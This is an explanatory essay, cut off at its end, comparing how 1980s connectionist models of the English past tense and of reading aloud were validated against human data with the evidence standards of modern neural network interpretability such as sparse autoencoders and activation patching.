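# How connectionist models were validated in the 1980s, and whether neural network interpretability repeats the same standards

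## What was being validated then, and what is being validated now

Connectionism models mental processes with networks of simple, neuron-like units. It began in the 1940s and had a major revival in 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their research group published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP). Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field, whose researchers try to find out what goes on inside neural networks that already work, such as the language models behind today's chatbots. Both groups have had to argue that their account of a hidden process is correct, and both have relied on matching outputs, damaging parts of a network, and finding inner units that seem to mean something. How much this evidence proves depends on what each group set out to establish.

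### How a PDP network works

A connectionist network consists of units and connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. To update a unit, the computer multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection between them, and adds up the results:

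net input = (weight₁ × activation₁) + (weight₂ × activation₂) + … + bias

The bias is a constant that makes the unit easier or harder to switch on. A curved function then turns the net input into the unit's new activation. With the commonly used logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−net input)), a net input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a net input of 2 gives about 0.88, and a net input of −2 gives about 0.12. *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence* (McClelland, 1988) explained that without the curve, extra layers of units add no computing power.

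The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network that classifies animals. Its input units stand for characteristics such as "has hooves" or "swims", and its output units stand for animals such as "horse" or "pig". With a hundred units on each side there are 10,000 weights, far too many to set by hand. The modeller therefore starts with random weights and lets a learning rule correct them. An early one, the delta rule, changes each weight by this amount:

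change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input activation

Suppose the "horse" unit should be at 1 but is at 0.6, the "has hooves" unit is at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight between them rises by 0.04, so the next input with hooves will push the "horse" unit slightly higher.

The delta rule only works where inputs connect directly to outputs. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that such networks cannot compute some very simple functions, for example "one or the other but not both". A layer of hidden units between input and output removes this limit, but the training data give correct values only for the outputs, so for years it was unclear how to train the hidden units. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams set out in 1986, solves this by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error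 and adjusting its weights to reduce that error.

Modellers chose what the input and output units stood for, but training determined what the hidden units did. So when a modeller found a hidden unit that responded to some sensible category, it looked like a discovery. Often, though, no single unit stood for anything much, because the representation was distributed, meaning that each item was a pattern over many units and each unit took part in representing many items.

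### What the 1986 volumes hoped to show

The PDP group argued against the view that the mind works like a digital computer, storing symbols and applying rules to them. On that view, a speaker forms the past tense by retrieving a verb and adding "-ed", with a separate memory for the exceptions. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, list facts that fit this view poorly. Many exceptions partly follow the rule ("keep" and "kept", "say" and "said"). People identify a letter more accurately inside a familiar word than on its own, which should not happen if the mind finishes identifying letters before it starts on words. Brain damage rarely wipes out one ability while leaving the others untouched.

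PDP modellers proposed that a system containing no rules could produce rule-like behaviour. Rogers and McClelland compare this to the way bees make a honeycomb without a plan for hexagons. The bees pack together and extrude wax, and the pressure from all sides produces the shape. The second of the 1986 volumes applied the idea to speech recognition, memory, language comprehension and, most famously, the English past tense. *The New Associationism* (2026) reprints a passage in which the group hoped for "computationally sufficient and psychologically accurate mechanistic accounts of the phenomena of human cognition".

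McClelland wrote that most connectionist models in psychology aimed at a level of description that behavioural experiments could assess, and were not meant as maps of neural circuits. A model could therefore be "psychologically accurate" without being accurate about neurons. Scale alone ruled out a neural map, since by Rogers and McClelland's account a PDP model uses tens to thousands of units to approximate states that may involve up to tens of billions of neurons. Even with a perfect recording of a brain, a modeller would not have known which neurons to compare with which unit, so the evidence had to come mostly from what people said and did, and how long they took.

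### What interpretability researchers study

Interpretability researchers now mostly study transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads compute how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and transfer information from them. Another block of units then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running total for that token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

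A PDP modeller would recognise how a large language model is trained. The network predicts the next token, and backpropagation adjusts the weights according to how wrong the prediction was. But the model's size would be unfamiliar. Open Education Alberta's *Can Large Language Models Inform Cognitive Science?*, an essay by a veteran connectionist modeller, puts ChatGPT at roughly 175 billion adjustable parameters, a figure for an early version.

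Interpretability researchers describe such a network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activity that is supposed to stand for something, such as a curve in an image or a place name in a text. One neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, though ideally each feature would have its own neuron (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular task. One much-studied circuit consists of attention heads that together identify the recipient in a sentence about giving.

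The usual tool for pulling features out of polysemantic neurons is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which researchers train on the recorded activity of the one they want to understand. It turns an activity vector x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Each entry in the list has a direction of its own, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each scaled by the size of its entry. Training minimises

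‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty for active entries)

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original, the penalty keeps the list sparse, and the researcher picks λ to set the balance between them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a large example built on Anthropic's model Claude. The example represented a residual stream of about 10,000 numbers using 34 million units, of which only around 100 were active at any moment. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own unit. Slightly under half of all the units looked interpretable when Claude itself interpreted them.

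### Ablation and patching

Looking at features shows what information is present in a network. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers interfere.

Ablation means replacing a component's activity and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activity to zero. This is simple, but the component may never normally take that value, in which case the rest of the network receives an unusual input. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activity over many inputs, which keeps its typical contribution and removes whatever was specific to the current input. Resampled ablation substitutes the component's activity on another input. That value is realistic, but it may carry misleading information from the other input.

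Activation patching is more targeted. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it as three runs. In the clean run, the model reads, say, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and answers "Paris", and the researcher stores all its internal activity. In the corrupted run, the sentence is about the Colosseum and the answer is "Rome". In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum sentence again while the researcher overwrites one component's activity with the stored value from the clean run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries some of the difference between the two inputs. Suppose the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The patch has restored 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the difference.

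### The network changes sides

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability inherits almost all of its concepts, methods and standards of evidence from computational neuroscience and connectionism. These include distributed representations and the practice of working out what a neuron does by finding the inputs that excite it most. Polysemantic neurons surprised interpretability researchers in the 2010s, although neuroscientists had perhaps been reporting the equivalent in brains since 1998. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, see interpretability as repeating, for neural networks, psychology's earlier move from behaviourism, which studied only stimulus and response, to theories about mental representations.

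PDP modellers treated the network as a theory of the human mind, although *Networks and Theories* denied that it was one. Interpretability researchers are trying to explain the trained network itself, which takes the place of the mind in Davies and Khakzar's analogy. Their theory is something a person writes about the network, for instance that certain heads find a repeated name and others suppress it. Any comparison of the evidence has to take this difference into account.

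PDP modellers could also look inside their networks, and some did. The Open Education Alberta essay describes training one to solve logic problems and finding rules inside it like those taught to philosophy students. But looking inside the network only revealed what the theory was. It could not show that people solve logic problems that way, because nobody could examine a child's mind in the same way, or copy the child and repeat its learning with a month of speech left out.

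Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe a neural network exactly, repeat experiments on it perfectly, and intervene at any point inside it. This access allows a stricter test than matching outputs, which they call behavioural faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match as well, so that the activity it implies at each layer is close to the network's actual activity. PDP modellers could fit people's answers, errors and reaction times, but they had no layer-by-layer record of human processing to check their models against. Interpretability researchers usually can't attribute gaps in their evidence to lack of access, as PDP modellers fairly could.

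But access alone has not brought understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that one can know every weight in a network and still not know how it works. In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai took the limited progress on a system so easy to experiment on as weak evidence that the inherited framework is wrong. Sharkey replied that current ideas are probably closer to the right ones than Shai thinks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still calls interpretability largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement.

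Some researchers still use networks in the older way, analysing trained models to learn about language, biology or the mind. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that, in such work, a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the world and needs independent evidence. These researchers are in roughly the same position as the PDP group was.

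### Five questions for any piece of evidence

Whichever side the network is on, the same five questions help to tell strong evidence from weak.

- Would a rival explanation give the same result? Psychologists once took an interaction between two experimental factors as a sign that both acted on the same stage of mental processing. McClelland's cascade model of 1979, in which information flows continuously through several levels, produced such interactions from factors acting on different levels. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about ablation, where one and the same effect can fit several accounts of what the component does.

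- Could the method have succeeded on anything? With enough hidden units a network can learn any mapping from stimuli to responses, so the fact that it learned a task says little about how people do it. The modern counterpart is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property out of a network's activity. Davies and Khakzar note that a sufficiently flexible probe, given enough data, can memorise the answers whatever the network contains.

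- Does the result survive changes to arbitrary choices? McClelland acknowledged that assumptions about a model's training experience often play a major role in whether a simulation of child development works. In activation patching, results can change with the way the researcher corrupts the input and with the measure used to score the output, as Hu and colleagues report.

- Did anyone compare it with a control or baseline? Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA kept up conversations in 1966 although Weizenbaum had built no understanding of language into it, so fluent conversation on its own was never good evidence of understanding. For a circuit, a fair baseline might be a random set of components of the same size. For a feature dictionary, it might be the same procedure run on an untrained network.

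- Did it predict anything new? A modeller who already knows the data can keep adjusting until the model fits. Predictions made beforehand are harder to fake, and McClelland could point to experiments on speech errors, speech perception and learning that set out to test what particular connectionist models implied. He was careful to add that such experiments test only the model that prompted them, and that nobody can test the connectionist framework as a whole in this way.

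## Matching children's errors with the past-tense model

Children learning English often get worse at irregular verbs before they get better. A child who has been saying "came" and "went" starts to say "comed" and "goed", sometimes in the same conversation as the correct form, and may take years to stop. Adults don't say "comed", so the child can't have copied it. Psychologists took these errors as good evidence that the child had discovered a rule, "add -ed", and was applying it too widely. Jean Berko had also found in a 1958 experiment that children would add the ending to invented verbs, turning "rick" into "ricked".

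In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the second 1986 volume, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to show that a network with no rule inside it could make the same errors as children. Their evidence was behavioural fit, the agreement between a model's outputs and its target's behaviour. Few models in cognitive science have had their fit examined so closely.

### Inside the network

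The network has 460 input units for a verb's present tense and 460 output units for its past tense. It has no hidden units. Every input unit connects directly to every output unit, which makes 211,600 trainable weights.

The network's units have no order, so the modellers represented each word as overlapping triples of sounds, which distinguishes "pit" from "tip". With # marking the edge of a word, "came" becomes #-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-#. A separate unit for every possible triple would have required about two billion connections. The modellers therefore described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel and where in the mouth the speaker makes it, and let each unit stand for a triple of features. One of the units for "came" stands for "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant", which also fits many other words. The encoder also deliberately switches on most of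 the units that nearly match, which helps the network generalise.

Processing a verb then takes four steps.

1. A fixed encoder switches on the input units for the present tense.
2. Each output unit works out its net input, subtracting a threshold of its own instead of adding a bias. The logistic function then gives the probability that the unit switches on, not its level of activation. The modellers divided the net input by 200 first, so a result of 200 gives a 73% chance.
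3. During training, the program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off and should be on, every weight from an active input unit rises by 1 and the threshold falls by 1. If the unit is on and should be off, the changes go the other way. This is the perceptron rule, an all-or-nothing version of the delta rule.
4. A fixed decoder turns the output pattern back into a word.

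In most of the tests, the modellers gave the decoder a short list of candidates, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and it scored each one by how much of the output pattern it could account for. A second version could build its own answer from any string of sounds, but running it throughout training would have taken more than three years of computer time, so the modellers saved it for a final test.

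### A dip that arrives on schedule

Rumelhart and McClelland took 506 verbs and sorted them by frequency. Of the ten most common, eight were irregular ("come", "get", "give", "take", "go", "have", "feel", "make") and two were regular ("look", "live"). The next 410 included 334 regular verbs. They held back the remaining 86 for the final test. They trained the network on the first ten verbs for ten cycles, then added the 410 and trained it on all 420 for another 190 cycles. All the reported results come from this one run.

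For the first ten cycles the network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs, but at cycle 11 its performance on the common irregular verbs dropped. Until about cycle 30, forms like "comed" and "camed" together scored higher than "came". After that the correct forms scored higher again, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Children also get irregular verbs right at first, then wrong, then right again.

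But the modellers also changed the training set at cycle 11, raising the share of regular verbs from 20% (2 of 10) to 80% (336 of 420). The network saw 20 regular examples and 80 irregular ones in the first ten cycles combined, then 336 regular and 84 irregular in cycle 11 alone. Each regular verb that the network got wrong strengthened the connections leading to an "-ed" ending. "Come" shares input units with many of those verbs, so the network began to produce the ending for it too.

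The chapter includes a toy network, with eight input units and eight output units, in which the cause is easy to see. Each input pattern contains one unit from 1–3, one from 4–6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two units and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. After 20 rounds of training on only these two patterns, the network gets each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. The modellers then train it on all 18 possible patterns. Nine of them contain unit 7, and eight of those nine require an 8 in the output. After ten rounds, the network has started to treat the exception as regular. After 40, it still gets the exception wrong more than half the time, but by 500 it nearly always gets it right.

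This example uses no words and no data from children. A network of this kind will get worse at an exception and then recover whenever many regular cases arrive at once soon after it has learned that exception. The curve therefore explains children's errors only if children experience something similar.

Rumelhart and McClelland knew this and defended the schedule, though they admitted that it exaggerated both the contrast between early and late learning and the suddenness of the change. They wrote that children hear all sorts of verbs from the start but can learn the past tense only of verbs whose present tense they already know fairly well. The first verbs they know are the most common ones, which are mostly irregular. Then their vocabulary grows explosively, and most of the new verbs are regular. The change would look abrupt on a scale of years. This explanation is reasonable and can be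 tested. If it is right, the share of regular verbs in a child's vocabulary should jump before the errors begin.

### The verbs that children know

Two years later the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince checked it in *On Language and Connectionism*, the most influential critique of the model. They began by calling the model a "tour de force", and admired how "precise empirical predictions flow out of the model as it operates autonomously", without a theorist adjusting it to fit the facts. They thought the study of language acquisition would progress faster if all its theories met such standards.

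They then counted the verbs in recorded speech from three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development. For each child, the table compares the stage at which the child began adding "-ed" to irregular verbs with the stage just before it. The number of different verbs in each sample is in brackets.

| Learner | Regular verbs just before the errors | Regular verbs when the errors begin |
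|---|---|---|
| Network | 20% (10) | 80% (420) |
| Adam | 43% (44) | 55% (83) |
| Eve | 51% (49) | 45% (53) |
| Sarah | 43% (58) | 51% (84) |

Eve's share of regular verbs fell, and her vocabulary hardly grew. Across all the children and stages, the share stayed fairly close to half. The children also heard irregular verbs far more often than regular ones, by about three to one in the speech around Eve while she was making the errors.

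These counts come from samples of only 713 utterances each, and short samples catch common verbs, which are mostly irregular, more easily than rare ones. The real share of regular verbs may therefore have risen more than the table suggests, but a jump from 20% to 80% would probably still show up in samples of this size.

Plural nouns support the same conclusion without a count of children's verbs. Nearly all English nouns are regular, even the common ones, so no child goes through a stage when irregular plurals dominate. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots". A child's accuracy on irregular words can evidently dip without a sudden influx of regular ones.

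Pinker and Prince suggested a different cause. At first a child may know both "go" and "went" without realising that one is the past tense of the other. Adam used "fell down" ten times in one sample without once using "fall". Children can look for a pattern between present and past forms only once they start to pair them. The network did not have to learn which forms went together, because the modellers supplied every verb already paired with its past tense.

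### Right errors for the wrong reasons

The network resembled children in other ways besides the curve. Preschoolers often leave a verb unchanged in the past tense if it already ends in t or d, even when that is a mistake, and the network came to do the same. Children tend to say "eated" when they are younger and "ated" when they are older, and forms like "ated" also became more common relative to forms like "eated" as the network was trained. Different kinds of irregular verb were difficult for the network in roughly the same order as for children. Preschoolers regularise verbs like "blow" about 80% of the time, but verbs like "catch" only about 10%.

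Pinker and Prince reanalysed that last result. They ranked six classes of verb by how often children regularised them and again by the network's behaviour, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.77 for cycles 11 to 15, but 0.31 for the next five cycles and 0.14 for the ten after that. The children's data covered ages one and a half to five, so there was no obvious reason to prefer the five cycles that fitted best.

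They then tried a baseline with no network. They counted how many irregular verbs in the training set shared each vowel change and ranked the classes by the average count, which gave a correlation of 0.71. With only six classes, the difference between 0.77 and 0.71 isn't meaningful. Any learner sensitive to how common a vowel change is, including one that stores explicit rules, could do about as well.

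For "ated" they had stronger evidence, because they could show that children and the network make the error in different ways. The network always receives "eat" as input and produces "ated" by blending a vowel change with the regular ending. Children seem to mistake "ate" for a basic verb and add the ending to it. They also say "wenting" and "thoughting", which such a blend could not produce. In one experiment, Stan Kuczaj gave children a sentence about the future, which contains the basic form, and asked them to change it to the past tense. Errors like "ated" almost disappeared.

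### One test, several scores

The modellers tested the network on 86 verbs they had held back from training and found that it had learned something general. For the irregular verb "weep" it produced "wept" as well as "weeped", and for "cling" it produced "clung" as well as "clinged". It never used the wrong version of the regular ending, such as a d sound where English has a t sound.

How well the model did on unseen verbs depends on what one counts. Rumelhart and McClelland reported that more than 90% of the output features were correct across all the unseen verbs, though guessing alone would get about half of them right. They then ran the free decoder and treated any word with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, or 83%, the correct past tense was among the responses. Using the same data, Pinker and Prince counted 24 of the 72 as failures, which leaves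 67%. The model gave no response for six of these verbs, including "jump" and "soak". For the other 18, it gave a wrong form, either alone or alongside the right one. Some were very strange, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

Rumelhart and McClelland anticipated criticism of their model's errors by pointing out that children make errors too. In Berko's study, kindergarten and first-grade children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments underestimate what children know, and that children outgrow these errors. No adult is unsure of the past tense of "soak". Their answer seems right, because Rumelhart and McClelland had themselves taken the end of training to correspond to the last, adult-like stage.

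### What the network cannot learn, and what it learns too easily

Some of the network's limits come from its coding of words. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so they produce the same input, and the network cannot give one the past tense "rang" and the other "wrung". In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". The two words contain the same set of sound triples, so the original triple code represents them identically.

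In other ways the network is too capable. No human language forms words by reversing other words, such as turning "pit" into "tip", but the network can learn this rule as easily as it learns to copy a word unchanged. It only needs a strong connection from each input unit for features A-B-C to the output unit for C-B-A. Pinker and Prince argued that a model of human learners should explain why languages avoid such rules. A model that learns them easily doesn't explain this, which is an example of the broader worry that a flexible enough model can fit anything.

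### The missing rival

Pinker and Prince's most important objection was that Rumelhart and McClelland had judged the network "only by a global comparison of its overall output behavior" with that of children. They had not compared it with a rule-based theory or any other, and there was "no apportioning of credit or blame" among the network's parts. A good match might come from something essential to PDP, such as having one set of weights for all verbs, or from something accidental, such as the training schedule or the decoder's list of candidates. It might also come from something that any equally detailed theory would share.

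The blurring of the input illustrates the problem. The extra units always match the middle sound of the triple and one of its neighbours. The theory of PDP networks does not require this arrangement. It works because sounds in real languages mostly interact with the sounds next to them, a fact the modellers took from linguistics.

Pinker and Prince sketched a simple rule-based learner to show what a rival model could do. It stores a candidate rule for each verb it receives, and a rule gains one point of strength for every verb that follows it. To form a past tense, the learner multiplies each rule's strength by how well the rule matches the verb, then applies the rule with the highest score. Suppose the rule behind "spoke" has a strength of 1 and matches "speak" at 0.75, while the "-ed" rule has a strength of 2 and matches at 0.2. The scores are 0.75 and 0.4, so the learner produces "spoke".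 After two more regular verbs, the "-ed" rule has a strength of 4 and scores 0.8, so the learner produces "speaked". A learner made entirely of rules can therefore also start making errors on verbs it previously got right.

They did not offer this sketch as a serious theory, and they admitted that nobody had yet built a rule-based model as explicit as the network. So it is a little unfair to blame the modellers for not comparing their network with one. But they could have varied their own model by keeping the mixture of verbs constant, removing the blurring or starting again with a different random sequence. The learning phase took 260 hours of computer time, which may have put them off. Without such experiments, having every weight available was not much help. Pinker and Prince remarked that it was hard to tell why the network left verbs ending in t or d unchanged, because its learning was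 spread over hundreds of thousands of connections.

### Replies from the connectionists

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman addressed the problem of the training schedule. In 1991 they trained networks with hidden units on an artificial language resembling English, keeping the vocabulary the same size throughout. Performance on individual irregular verbs still got worse and then recovered. In 1993 they started a network on 20 verbs, added more a few at a time, and again found errors like those of children. Gary Marcus replied in 1995 that the later model's errors also began only after an abrupt change in the training, and that it regularised verbs like "hit" more often than verbs with a vowel change, while children do the opposite. The 1991 study weakens the objection to the 1986 model, since it shows that a network's performance can decline temporarily without a sudden increase in regular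 verbs. But Marcus had good reasons to doubt that these declines resemble children's closely enough.

By 2002 the two sides were comparing predictions. James McClelland and Karalyn Patterson argued that if people have a separate rule for regular verbs, children should acquire it suddenly and apply it uniformly, regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. They read the evidence as showing that children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and that both sound and meaning affect how people use it. In the same exchange, Pinker and Michael Ullman read much of the same evidence as support for rules.

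Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, looked back on the argument after 25 years and wrote that it was "not clear who 'won'". Both are connectionists, and they valued the model mainly for changing what people thought was possible. It had seemed logically necessary that speakers use both a rule and memory, because the rule that produces "baked" can't produce "took", and memory can't supply the past tense of a verb the speaker has never heard. The model did both jobs with a single procedure.

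Rumelhart and McClelland's more careful claim was only that PDP models "may provide a mechanism sufficient to capture lawful behavior". One working network is decent evidence for that, even with an artificial training schedule. But they also concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules". Because this second claim is about children, it faces serious problems from the artificial schedule, the lack of a rival model for comparison, and the fact that the network and children produce "ated" by different routes.

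### Modern networks

Modern networks have removed some of the old technical objections. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the past tense with an encoder-decoder, a network that reads a word one sound at a time and then produces its answer one sound at a time. It does not need triples or a separate decoder with a list of candidates. According to *How do we get there?* (2022), it was almost perfect on regular verbs it had not seen before and got 28.6% (five) of the unseen irregular verbs right. The low score on irregular verbs is not much of a failure, because a person who had never heard "went" would say "goed".

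Kirov and Cotterell concluded that such a network could serve as a model of human cognition. Corkery and colleagues (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, tested this on invented verbs, which have no correct past tense, to see whether the network responded as people do. They trained the same network many times from different random starting points and found that its agreement with people varied from run to run. This weakens conclusions drawn from a single run, such as those in the 1986 chapter. They then pooled the runs, treating each as one participant in the experiment. Like people, the pooled model gave more irregular answers for invented verbs that sounded like many real irregular ones. But it was poor at predicting people's responses to particular verbs, and an older rule-based model did better.

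Other designs have not clearly matched people's answers either. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) found some evidence that transformers match people better than the earlier kind of network, but also that changes that made a network more accurate did not always make it more like a person. In *How do we get there?*, the transformers' success on regular verbs depended heavily on the number of different regular verbs in the training set and their share of the vocabulary. In the 1986 model, that share jumped from 20% to 80%. The transformers' answers on invented verbs still matched people's only weakly.

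## Matching adult reading, and whether a network that fits is a theory

The data the past-tense model had to match were mostly children's mistakes. Research on reading aloud offered finer data, because psychologists can measure, to within a few milliseconds, how long an adult takes to start saying a printed word. English spelling also raises the same puzzle as English verbs. Most words ending in "-int" rhyme with "mint", "pint" is an exception, and readers can pronounce "bint" even if they have never seen it.

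The usual explanation of reading aloud in the 1980s was the dual-route theory, whose best-known defender is the psychologist Max Coltheart. On this theory, readers look up whole words in a mental dictionary and separately apply spelling-to-sound rules. They get the pronunciation of "pint" from the dictionary and that of "bint" from the rules. *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming* (Seidenberg and McClelland, 1989) described a network with neither a dictionary nor rules.

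### A network that reads single words

The network has 400 input units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 output units for sound. It uses the past-tense model's code for sound and a similar code for spelling, based on triples of letters. Each input unit has a table of ten first letters, ten middle letters and ten last letters, chosen at random, and switches on when a word contains any of the 1,000 triples they can form. Many words can switch on the same unit, but the pattern across all 400 units can distinguish them.

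Seidenberg and McClelland trained the network by backpropagation on 2,897 one-syllable words. In each of 250 rounds, the program drew words at random, favouring common ones. "The" came up about ten times as often as "rake", though it is more than 69,000 times as frequent in real text. Training on the true frequencies would have taken months. They also argued that beginning readers meet a narrower range of frequencies than adults do, and a further run with a wider range gave similar results.

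The modellers decided which pronunciation the network had produced by comparing its output with the correct one and with every alternative that differed by a single sound. The correct pronunciation was the best match for all but 77 words. Some errors looked like ones people make, such as "spook" with the vowel of "book". In a few cases the modellers had entered a wrong pronunciation by accident, and the network's output was closer to the right one. For instance, they had typed "jays" with an s sound at the end, but the output had a z, as in "days".

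Speed was harder to model, because the network computes its output in a single step and takes equally long over every word. The modellers used an error score instead:

error score = sum over all sound units of (target activation − actual activation)²

A well-learned word produces an output close to its target, so its error score is low. Seidenberg and McClelland assumed that a clearer output would let a speaker start sooner, though they did not model speech itself. In most of their simulations, a person's naming time in milliseconds was about ten times the error score plus a constant of 500 to 600. A word with a score of 6 should therefore take about 20 milliseconds longer to name than a word with a score of 4.

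### What the error scores matched

Adults name common words faster than rare ones. They are also slower on exception words such as "pint", but mainly when the word is rare. In an experiment by Roman Taraban and McClelland, rare exception words took 32 milliseconds longer to name than rare regular words. For common words the difference was 13 milliseconds, small enough to be due to chance. The network's error scores for rare exception and rare regular words differed by 2.48, which converts to about 25 milliseconds. For common words the scores hardly differed.

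Seidenberg and McClelland repeated this comparison for 14 conditions from eight experiments. The size of the exception effect in people correlated with its size in the network at 0.915. The network also reproduced slower naming for words like "soap", whose ending no other one-syllable word shares, and for made-up words like "mave", which resembles both "gave" and "have".

A small experiment on the network shows where these effects come from. After training, "tint" had an error score of 8.92. Ten extra rounds of training on "mint" lowered the score a little, and ten on "pint" raised it. Ten on "tint" brought it down to 2.50. Training on any word adjusts the same weights, so training on a regular word lowers the error on others like it, while training on an exception raises it. A very common exception is trained often enough to overcome this. The effects of frequency and regularity, which other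 theories treated separately, have the same cause in the network.

The network apparently failed to match one result. Robert Glushko had found in 1979 that people are 17 milliseconds slower on regular words, such as "gave", that have an irregular neighbour, but the network showed almost no difference on Glushko's words. Seidenberg and McClelland attributed his result to the design of the experiment, in which readers repeatedly saw the same spelling with different pronunciations. An earlier study supported this explanation. It had found that the large effect appeared when the list repeated spellings and disappeared when it did not.

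These results are better evidence than the past-tense curve. The modellers trained the network on pronunciations and never on naming times, so training could not have forced the match with people's times. They also say that they kept their initial choices for the number of hidden units and the learning rate. The error score is a weaker part of the argument, because calculating it requires the correct answer, which the modellers supplied, and its connection with the time people take to speak is an assumption.

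### Made-up words

In a 1990 critique, *On the Association between Connectionism and Data*, Derek Besner and three colleagues tested whether the network could pronounce words outside its training set, and it did far worse than people. *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords* (Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg, 1995) gives the percentages of regular pronunciations for three lists of made-up words, along with the percentages for a repaired network.

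| | Based on regular words ("hean", from "dean") | Based on exceptions ("heaf", from "deaf") | A harder list ("frane") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 93.8 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| 1989 network | 60.5 | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| Repaired network | 94.2 | 69.8 | 88.8 |

Besner's group and Coltheart took the low scores as confirmation of the dual-route theory. A dictionary alone is enough to pronounce both "mint" and "pint", so perhaps the network had learned to imitate the dictionary without learning the rules.

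Seidenberg and McClelland (1990), in *More Words but Still No Lexicon*, accepted that people did better than the network but disputed the size of the gap. Besner's group had marked "kead" as wrong when it rhymed with "dead", although that was the more common pronunciation of "-ead" in the training words. The group had also apparently marked the network more strictly than people, allowing it only one correct answer per item. By Seidenberg and McClelland's own count, the network got 25% of Glushko's items and 41.3% of the harder list wrong. People failed to give a regular pronunciation for only about 11% of the harder list, so a large gap remained.

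They offered two explanations. First, the network had learned fewer than 3,000 words, while an adult knows about 30,000. Second, the sound code represented similar words too much alike, so most errors differed from the correct pronunciation by just one feature of one sound. They now said they had been wrong to write in 1989 that the code made no important difference. They predicted that a better code, with only a modest increase in vocabulary, might greatly improve the reading of made-up words.

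The reply was less convincing on lexical decision, the task of telling real words from made-up ones. Besner's group set the network's threshold so that it rejected 5.2% of real words, as people had in the experiment, and found that it accepted 28% of the made-up ones. Seidenberg and McClelland objected that this compared one simulated reader with the average of 28 people. Borowsky and Besner (2006) still described the network's accuracy in that setting as quite poor.

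### The repair

Plaut and colleagues attributed the network's difficulty with made-up words to what they called dispersion. In the triple code, the letter L belongs to different triples in "log", "glad" and "split", so the network has to learn its pronunciation separately for each one. Their new code has one set of units for the consonants before the vowel, one for the vowel and one for the consonants after it. Common letter groups such as "th" and "ea" have their own units. The units within each set have a fixed order, which works because English rarely allows the same consonants in both orders.

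The repaired network has 108 input units, 100 hidden units and 57 output units. Plaut and colleagues trained two copies on the old word list plus 101 other words, and on the sounds of individual letters and letter groups. One copy made six errors on the training words and the other made two. On two of the three lists of made-up words, the copies gave regular pronunciations about as often as people did. On the third they did so less often, but usually for a sensible reason. For example, they pronounced "grook" to rhyme with "book", as do 11 of the 12 real words with that ending. If one accepts any pronunciation found in a real word with the same ending, people score 95.9% and the network 97.7%. Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) extended this work in an article that became the standard account.

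This result refuted the claim that no single network could read both exception words and made-up words. In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart accepted that if the result held, the dispute would become empirical and would be settled by finding predictions on which the two theories differ.

The repaired network's vocabulary had barely grown, so the small vocabulary can't have been the main problem. Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, pointed out that a rule-based program had also learned to pronounce made-up words from essentially the same list. She suspected that the new code accounted for all of the improvement. An earlier version of the repair had added both the new code and connections that let the network settle gradually into an answer, and its designers had stressed the connections. The 1995 network has no such connections and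 still reads made-up words well, which supports Andrews. But the new code divides words into the letter groups and sounds that a rule-based theory uses. The modellers chose these parts, and the network learned how to connect them.

### One word at a time

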